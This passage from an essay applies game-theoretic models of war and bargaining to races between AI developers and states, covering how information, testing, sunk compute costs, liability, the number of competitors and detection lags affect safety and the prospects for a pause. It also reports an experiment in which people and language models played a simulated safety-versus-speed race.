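Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by taking the extra risk. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake it. In general, the leader's safety level is the size of its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.05, the safety level would be only 0.1 and the chance of disaster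 would be 90%.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A larger *μ* means differences in capability matter more and cutting corners matters less.

| Largest possible capability, *μ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
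| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest, because a team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it needs to cut corners and is less willing to do it. The last two columns differ because winners take risks for different reasons. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even a very capable leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. As *μ* grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. Armstrong and colleagues called their result "the curse of too much information".

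### Adding luck to the race

In that model the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in the published version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. State *i* has capability *x<sub>i</sub>* and safety level *s<sub>i</sub>*, so its performance is *k<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*. It wins with probability

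e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup>/(e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

if it is state 1. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 3, a state whose performance is 0.1 better wins 57% of the time. When *m* is 20, it wins 88% of the time. The payoffs are the same as before, with *η* as the symbol for enmity.

More safety makes a state less likely to win but makes a win more likely to be worth having. If two states know they are equally capable, the formulas imply that each chooses a safety level equal to the smaller of 2/(*mη*) and 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when both capabilities are public and enmity is 0.9.

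| The leader's advantage in capability | *m* = 3 | *m* = 6 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 4% |

A state that knows it is far behind gains little by cutting corners on safety, because it will probably lose anyway, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. Two states that know they are level both have a strong reason to cut corners, especially if a small advantage is enough to win the race.

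If capabilities are secret, each state has to base its choice on its own capability. A weak state takes risks because it doesn't know how far behind it is, and a strong state is careful even when its rival is just behind. Making capabilities public makes some races safer and others more dangerous. In the main example, where *η* is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. If neither state knows even its own capability, the race is at least as safe as when each knows its own, and usually safer.

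Several cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would give up a race it thought it was losing, but he offered no proof, and the Americans built missiles faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, then made the American satellite program a priority, and it succeeded within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals to build their own.

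The missile case only partly fits the model. In 1961 the United States learned that it was far ahead, which under the model should have calmed the race, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000 missiles. The cases make the argument plausible but don't test it, because they show how quickly states built things and not how much safety they gave up to do it.

The race for the atomic bomb is a better illustration of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. More effort might have made little difference, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would require, and funding rose sharply. The United States later went ahead with its first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a fusion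 reaction could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some still worried until the test was over.

This suggests that openness is more useful early in a race than near the end. In their 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid AI progress could make states less careful, and noted that experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. Many developers now expect important breakthroughs much sooner. If they also believe that a small lead will decide the race, telling them they are evenly matched could be dangerous.

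Disaster is more likely if the loser can cause one too. The examples so far count only the winner's safety, but an AI developer that is behind can still lose control of its own systems during testing. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, since its rival's carelessness can undo it. With the values from the main example, if nobody knows any developer's capability and the better performer always wins, the chance of disaster rises from 20% when only the winner's safety matters to 56% when the winner's and loser's safety matter equally.

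None of this contradicts the models of war in which information brings peace. Emery-Xu and colleagues reject treating such a race as bargaining over shares of a prize, because the winner may suddenly gain so much power. The states in their model can't make each other offers, so they can use what they learn only to decide how hard to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that information could play a different role if agreements were possible.

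In the example, when *m* is 6 and the two states are level, racing is worth only 0.20 to each. If both could agree to race with complete safety, the agreement would be worth 0.55 to each. Public information would show them that they were in the situation where they had most to gain from a deal. But if one kept to the agreement, the other could raise its payoff to about 0.64 by lowering its safety level to 0.8. Revealing that a race is close is therefore much safer when rivals can also check that neither is lowering its safety level.

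### Learning one's own strength

In the models discussed so far, each side either knows its own strength or has no way to learn it. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can spend resources to learn its own strength before it bargains. The model is about war, but AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how thoroughly to test their own systems.

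As in the earlier examples, S makes an offer to D, and the prize is worth 100. S makes only one offer, and if D refuses it, the two sides go to war. At first neither side knows how strong D is. The value of war to D is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 60, and the two sides' combined cost of war is 30. D can pay to learn exactly what war would be worth to it, but S can't see whether D has done so.

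If S is sure that D hasn't learned its strength, S offers 40, the average value of war to D, and D accepts. But this offer gives D the strongest reason to learn. Half of the time, D would discover that war was worth more than 40, by an average of 10, and would refuse the offer. Learning is therefore worth 5 to D. If S is sure that D has learned its strength, S offers 50 to reduce the risk of war. Learning is then worth only 1.25, because D will seldom refuse.

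When learning costs between 1.25 and 5, S can't be sure whether D will learn. If S expected D to learn, S would offer 50, but then learning would not be worth the cost to D. If S expected D not to learn, S would offer 40, and D would then learn. So D learns only some of the time, and S offers an amount between 40 and 50. The table follows from the paper's formulas.

| Cost of learning | Chance that D learns | S's offer | Chance of war |
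|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50 | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 44.5 | 34% |
| 4.9 | 80% | 40.2 | 40% |
| 6 | 0% | 40 | 0% |

War is most likely when the cost of learning is moderate. As the cost rises, D learns less often, but S also offers less, and a D that discovers it is strong is more likely to refuse. Once the cost is too high for learning to be worthwhile, D never learns and always accepts.

Gibilisco and colleagues find another way for moderate costs to cause war. If D's possible strengths vary widely compared with the cost of war, S offers less to a D that knows its strength than to one that doesn't, because an offer that satisfied even the strongest D would give up too much. But S can't tell whether D knows its strength, so it sometimes makes the low offer to a D that doesn't. That D refuses, although it would have accepted an offer equal to the average value of war. Here, learning can prevent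 a war by showing D that it is weaker than it thought.

For AI developers, this means better testing can make conflict more or less likely, depending on how good the testing was before. In the example, reducing the cost of learning from 6 to 4.9 raises the chance of war from zero to 40%, but reducing it further to 1 lowers the chance to 25%. Making evaluations expensive would be a poor way to keep the peace, because developers who stayed ignorant of their own models would also stay ignorant of the danger.

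A developer may also be able to show that it has tested its models without revealing the results. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that states could do something similar by publicizing a military exercise while keeping its lessons secret. In the example, if S could see that D had learned its strength, S would offer 50. If learning costs 3, D would learn openly, and the chance of war would fall from 34% to 25%. If it costs 6, D would also learn openly, because the better offer would more than cover the cost, but the chance of war would rise from zero to 25%.

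Other developers can learn from METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic that the company has studied how fast it is improving, but they can't see most of what it found. If they were negotiating a limit on development with Anthropic, it might get better terms simply because they knew it had done this study.

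## What it costs to keep racing, and who pays

In the war models, both sides lose something in every battle. Because settling would avoid these combined losses, some deals would leave both sides better off than fighting on. AI developers also spend heavily, but they earn revenue from what they build, and the worst harm they could do would fall mostly on other people. They may therefore have much less reason to settle than two armies do.

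### What a pause would save

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. OpenAI will probably not list its shares until 2027 (Parekh 2026, in the newsletter *AI*). Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but net losses are a poor guide to what racing costs. Of the $42 billion that Anthropic lost in 2025, $34 billion was an accounting charge (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Its operating loss that year was more than $8 billion (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

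Since then Anthropic has come close to breaking even. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). Without the adjustments, it had an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3% of revenue (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026).

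A cost gives a company a reason to settle only if settling would save the money, and Anthropic has already committed much of its future spending. By September it had agreed to buy $518 billion of computing power and could cancel little of it. By November its commitments had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That sum averages more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue at the end of October was running at about $81 billion a year. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for the computing it has ordered, but it warns investors that its growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

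Suppose two developers each spend 30 a year on training new models, only to stay level with each other. If both stopped, each would save 30, just as two armies would save the cost of the next battle. But if each owes 25 of the 30 for chips it can't return, stopping saves only 5, plus whatever it can earn by using the chips for other work, such as serving customers. That could be a lot, so a short mutual pause might even raise profits. A long pause would be harder to afford for a company that had ordered its chips expecting to sell better models every year.

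A shortage of money differs somewhat from the cost of battle as a pressure to settle, because it hurts some developers much more than others. Google was already planning in June to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A company that can't raise money has to drop out, and the others can carry on without it, so the result is closer to the collapse of one army than to a settlement.

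### A yearly chance of losing everything

The risk of disaster probably matters more than the money spent on racing. Suppose everything two developers own and expect to earn is worth 1,000 in total. Racing adds 20 a year compared with pausing, but each year of racing carries some chance of a disaster that would destroy all of it. The developers gain from pausing only if the yearly chance of disaster is above 20/1,000, or 2%.

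Suppose two rivals each gain 10 a year from racing and each have 500 to lose. One thinks racing carries a 1% chance each year of losing the 500, and the other thinks the chance is 4%. The first expects to be 5 a year better off by racing and the second expects to be 10 a year worse off, so only the second wants to stop.

The first developer would have to learn about the danger to change its mind. Discovering that its rival was stronger than it had thought might be enough in the war models, but it would make no difference here. If the first developer's share fell from a half to a quarter, it would gain 5 a year from racing and have 250 to lose, so its threshold would still be 2%.

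Developers learn very little about the danger from racing without a disaster. Suppose the chance of disaster is either 1% or 4% a year. Each year without one multiplies the odds in favor of 1% by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, so the odds take more than 22 years to double. If the true figure were 4%, there would be a 60% chance that the developers had lost everything by then. They need evidence that comes sooner, such as test results or smaller accidents.

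The two developers might not have to agree about the danger if one could pay the other. The second developer would pay up to 10 a year to stop the race, and the first would accept anything over 5. With equal shares, a payment can work whenever the average of the two estimates is above 2%. But the first developer would have a reason to understate its worry, just as the states in Fearon's theory exaggerate how hard they would fight.

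Even experts may be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, decided not to go ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. Calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had used the right model. An early hydrogen bomb, for example, exploded with two and a half times its predicted force because its designers had misunderstood how one ingredient would behave.

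### Costs that fall on everyone else

The stake of 1,000 belongs to the two developers. Suppose that everyone else together would lose another 9,000 in a disaster and gain 30 a year from the faster progress that racing brings. Counting the developers too, racing brings in 50 a year and puts 10,000 at risk, so stopping is better overall if the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.5%. If both developers correctly put the chance at 1%, they gain 10 a year on average by racing, while everyone else loses 60.

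The two developers in this case have no secrets and no disagreement, and could trust each other completely, but they would still keep racing because neither wants a deal. The people who do want one are not part of the negotiation. The war models don't explain this, because they are about why two sides fail to reach a deal that both want.

The cost to outsiders could be enormous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. For some 340 million Americans, that is $34 trillion, more than 400 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

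One remedy is to make developers liable for the harm they cause. In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on the developer responsible can be a deterrent, even though the prospect of a shared catastrophe deters neither rival. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan points out that extinction and smaller disasters would come from the same failure to control the AI. A developer can't know in advance which it would cause, so the fear of paying damages for a smaller disaster can deter it from risking either. Liability works only while courts can enforce it, which they might not be able to do against a developer that had gained a decisive advantage.

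### When the least careful competitor sets the risk

Polborn's model shows why one cautious developer may not make anyone safer. In the model, several players each choose how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, so a player that is stricter than its rivals reduces its own chance of winning without reducing the danger.

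As a result, in every stable outcome where players don't randomize, they all choose equally loose restrictions, even if some care much more about winning than others. The player that cares most about winning determines how strict those restrictions can be. Polborn's players differ in how much they value winning, not in what they believe about the danger. But a developer that put the chance of disaster at 1% would probably limit the restrictions in a similar way, and its rival's estimate of 4% would then do nothing to restrain the race.

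Let *π* be the value of winning if a catastrophe would cost 1, *N* the number of players, and *α* a measure of how much a technological advantage helps a player win. A given level of restriction can last only if loosening it by 1% would reduce the chance of survival by at least

(*N* − 1)*απ*/(*N*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *π*/*N*)) percent.

If winning is a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad, and *α* is 10, this comes to 0.24% for two players and 0.16% for five. Two players will run more danger for a small advantage than five will, because with more rivals a small advantage is less likely to change who wins. If technology almost completely decides who wins, all players drop their restrictions, even if they value winning far less than surviving.

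Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Safety takes resources away from speed in this model, whereas imposing restrictions in the earlier model uses no resources. Their assumption seems closer to the present race, since safety research needs staff and chips. The earlier model may better describe decisions about how much an AI system is allowed to do without human approval.

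The newer model also explains how firms can race toward something they expect to leave them worse off. Suppose reaching AGI is worth 100 to the winner but has a 12% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 1,000. The winner can expect 88 − 120 = −32, so every firm would rather that nobody succeeded. But if four other firms will race anyway, a firm that stays out still expects to lose 120 from the possible disaster. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it expects to lose only about 102. Dziuda makes the same argument in UChicago Harris (2026), reasoning that a firm would suffer from the disaster whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

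The argument depends on how much danger the extra firm adds. If joining raised the chance of disaster from 12% to 14%, the firm would expect to lose about 123 and would do better to stay out. A leading developer whose discoveries help its rivals may add more danger than it admits when it says that others would build AGI anyway.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that firms race at an expected loss once the market passes a critical size. More money always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the market is below that size, because firms can afford more safety work as well as more speed, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the market is larger. According to this model, a fall in the stock market that left developers with less to spend would delay AGI, but might also make it more dangerous.

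They also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to slow down, because its rivals should then do the same. That conflicts with Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. A firm may want rules that bind the whole industry for the same reason, so its call for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested.

### Whether the leader or the laggard takes the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask which of two states is more likely to use a dangerous technology before it is ready. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker, safer one. Deploying may win the contest, achieve nothing or cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the contest lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which measures the enmity between the two.

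A simplified case shows why a laggard might gamble on deploying early. Suppose a state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of losing. Let the harm to it be 0 for winning, 1 for a disaster, and *e* for losing to the rival. The expected harm is *e* if it waits and 0.11 + 0.7*e* if it deploys, so deploying is better for it when *e* is above about 0.37. The laggard therefore waits if losing would be 30% as bad as a disaster, but gambles if losing would be 60% as bad.

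A state that is far behind gives up because it has so little chance of winning. A laggard is dangerous when it badly wants to win and is just capable enough to have a chance. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can then deploy equally powerful technology more safely. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it waits to use the technology until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous.

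This is compatible with the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that a close race is especially dangerous when a small advantage decides it, because the two models make different assumptions. In theirs, a state level with its rival can improve its chances only by being less careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that catches up has also learned how to make the technology safer. Helping a laggard catch up is therefore more likely to reduce the danger if the laggard learns about safety as well as gaining more powerful AI.

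Safety research can also backfire. In an example where losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, both states avoid the most powerful version of the technology if each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If research reduces that chance to just under 17%, they use it at every stage of the race, and the total danger rises. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this "risk compensation". It could happen to the two developers with a joint stake of 1,000. If they paused because the yearly chance of disaster was 2.5%, and safety work then lowered it to 1.9%, they would start racing again and run a risk the pause had avoided.

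The model leaves out the cost of research, but Stafford and colleagues suggest that a state that could no longer bear this cost might deploy a dangerous technology early to end the race, much as a country can start a war because an armed peace has become too expensive. They expect this to be rare, because most states would rather spend their money on other technologies. They also struggled to find a case in which research costs alone had become unsustainable for a state. Still, financial strain could make a race more dangerous without making a settlement more likely.

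### How bad a disaster has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* works out when self-interest alone would lead two states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses develops the technology slowly and with complete safety. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of experts. A safe victory is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and loss of control lowers both states' payoffs by *C*.

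If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)/0.15 − 1,

where *P* is its chance of winning if both do the same thing, and *B* is 0.15 divided by *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The table gives the thresholds for two equally capable states, calculated from the paper's formulas. Between the two thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does.

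| Winner's advantage, *W* | Uncertainty, *σ* | Both can settle on pausing if *C* is above | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty makes pausing easier because cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins. So does a smaller advantage for the winner, because there is less to gain from winning.

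When one state is well ahead, it may want to pause while the laggard wants to race. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and neither would switch given the other's choice. The leader doesn't want to risk a disaster when it will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees racing as its only chance to win. As in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an agreement would have to offer the laggard something besides safety.

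The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as very costly. Its evidence includes the open letters and opinion polls of 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. These show growing concern, but they don't show that any government puts the cost above the thresholds. The model also assumes that both states agree on the cost, so it can't represent rivals who estimate the danger differently. The paper leaves that case for future work.

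### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to such incentives. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

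The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The table shows what a player could expect from a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
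|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses unsafe once, the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Even when the maximum risk was 90%, a single unsafe choice could win the whole prize at little risk. But a rival could respond with an unsafe choice of its own, and if both kept making them, they would lose nearly everything.

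Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their willingness to take risks, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied each other. If a player was level with a rival and had just chosen safe development, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next by about 84%, which would take a probability of 50% to about 65%.

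The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step they were behind. But this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis excluded each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern seems to have reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han also say their results don't show that choices in one round caused those in the next.

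The experiment covers only part of the problem, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it and couldn't destroy a rival's winnings or harm an outsider. Players were risking their own money, which should make them more careful than if others bore most of the loss, but many still chose unsafe development. The game also gave them no way to negotiate, so it can't show whether they would have agreed to stop.

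In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People's choices varied widely, while most of the models repeated a few patterns. Claude Opus 5 responded to the danger much more sharply than people did, choosing unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

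These results don't mean that a language model would run an AI company more safely than a person. In one test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. With other models, changing the researchers' description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most adventurous raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the people in the experiment, willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

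## Whether a race can be paused before it is decided

Armies in the war models can stop after any battle and fight again if the peace fails. What they learn from fighting can lead them to settle, but only if they learn it before one of them collapses. In an AI race, developers may be unable to pause without giving a rival a permanent lead, and the race may end before anyone has learned enough to want a pause.

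### When firms can stop and start again

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could not restart. Fudenberg and Koh remove that restriction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each of two firms picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Safety research raises the safety threshold, the most advanced AI that firms can build without danger, at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than racing. If the leading firm goes past the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The danger lasts until safety research catches up, so a pause doesn't remove it immediately.

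Two firms that start level on the threshold can race, or they can pace, which here means moving forward together at speed *g*. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*. Profits therefore grow at *α* − *β* if both race and at *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace. Pacing gives up the difference in exchange for safety. If the hazard has the same value *λ* everywhere above the threshold, both firms do at least as well by pacing when

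*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If safety research moves half as fast as racing (*g* = 0.5) and *α* − *β* is 0.2, profits grow at 20% a year in a race and 10% a year with pacing. The hazard then has to reach 0.1 a year before pacing is as good as racing.

A firm has less reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless. If it does slow down, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of its own growth, which is 0.25 if *α* is 0.5. But while it is ahead, its own technology determines the danger, so slowing down can keep both firms safe until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 0.25, that temporary safety is worth more to the leader than the growth it loses, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

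The table follows from the paper's formulas, with current profits of 1 a year and a discount rate of 30%. For firms that are level with each other but already past the threshold, the last column gives the longest they would wait for safety research to catch up before they preferred to race on.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
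| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing | None |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 5 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 1.6 years |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Pacing | 2.3 years |

Even firms that are free to pause may therefore wait too long to do so. At a hazard of 0.15, two firms on the threshold could pace forever. If they have already gone so far that safety research needs two years to catch up, they will race instead, because waiting would mean two years of danger without any growth.

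In the middle rows, both firms prefer pacing but can still get stuck in a race. A firm that can restart loses little by testing whether its rival will cooperate. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival is still racing, and races again. It ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down. In the earlier example, where stopping was permanent, a firm's payoff fell from 11.8 to 7.4 if it stopped while its rival raced forever. The two examples use different numbers, but being able to restart makes it less risky to slow down first.

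Patience also has a different effect here than in war, where Slantchev found that patient states fight longer to get better terms. Patient AI firms are more willing to pace if the hazard rises as they get further past the threshold, because they care more about the worst danger, which comes late in the race. Faster safety research also encourages pacing, because firms then give up less growth. But if the hazard rises linearly from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

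### Progress that rivals can't see yet

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a deployment lag, during which a firm has a new capability internally but hasn't released it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of 1 − *g* for every year of lag before its rival sees anything. The rival then races too, but it can't close the gap because both are moving at full speed. In the example, with a lag of one year, the cheater would earn about 50% more than its rival until disaster occurred.

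With a hazard of 0.2 a year, the firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than about 4.6 years. The limit falls to 1.8 years at a hazard of 0.15 and 8 months at 0.12. Below 0.1 the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag, and at 0.25 or above they can sustain it with any lag. If real lags last only months, they should matter mainly when the firms are close to indifferent between racing and pacing.

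That may be too optimistic, because in the model a hidden system neither causes harm nor speeds up its developer's work. A real developer may use an unreleased system to build the next one, so its secret lead could grow faster than the formula allows. The paper suggests that outside evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal systems. They would have to report how capable those systems were, which is what developers are most reluctant to let them publish.

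### What keeps moving during a pause

A pause in AI development holds the best models at their present level, as a ceasefire holds armies in place, but much of what developers need to build better models can keep improving. The comparison in the table is an inference.

| | Ceasefire | Development pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stays frozen | The front line | The capability of each side's best model |
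| What advances anyway | Recruitment, supplies and fortifications | Chips and data centers, safety research, and algorithms unless the deal restricts them |
| How a side sees a breach | Usually by coming under attack | Through inspections, power use, spying or whistleblowers, perhaps months later |
| How fast a side can restart | As fast as it can move its troops | As fast as it can return chips and researchers to training |

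Both kinds of truce let the sides prepare for the next round, as some governments seem to have done during the talks Min studied. In an AI pause, this preparation may look harmless, because a country can build data centers to serve customers and later use them to train AI.

*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how growth in computing power could undermine a pause between the United States and China. In its scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying. It would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, because copying gets slower as the gap closes. Both sides' computing power doubles every six months during the pause. If the follower waits a year before it starts to cheat, it needs 8.6 months to catch up, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. Comparing the two countries' AI models during those two years would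 show no change in the gap.

The leader's only protection is to discover the cheating in time and restart. In the paper's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if its rival catches it in time. Cheating therefore gains a country nothing on average if its rival has at least a 32% chance of catching it in time. The less time there is to catch a cheater, the faster inspectors have to work and the more both countries have to pay for inspections.

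| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection time that deters cheating | Value of the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Shortly before month 19, the value of the pause falls to 1, and both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The pause could last until about month 32 if inspections cost half as much, but it could not begin if they cost twice as much. These dates depend on payoffs that the paper chose for illustration, but the general problem doesn't. Deterrence is also weaker than prevention, since a cheater facing a 32% chance of detection would still succeed 68% of the time.

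A pause stays workable for longer if the leader can restart quickly. If restarting takes the leader two months, the last workable date falls from month 19 to month 11. A traditional withdrawal clause could cause a much longer delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. If a country had to wait six months after discovering a breach, the follower's catch-up time would have to be at least 12.9 months, which is longer than it is even at the start. An AI treaty would need to let a country restart immediately when it had good evidence of cheating.

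A country must also be willing to restart the race. In one version of the example, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather stay paused and lose than take that risk, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, but by month 10 the inspections cost too much. The pause is therefore self-enforcing for only about four months.

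If the pause also requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and each can check that the other is doing it, the pause becomes more valuable and can last until about month 25. But countries that are closer in computing power have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause between them would work at the original cost of inspections.

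All this assumes that a temporary lead is worth having. In the paper's main scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during a three-year pause. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts in every scientific field. Cheating helps the follower only if it can use its lead before then.

### A proposal for a verified halt

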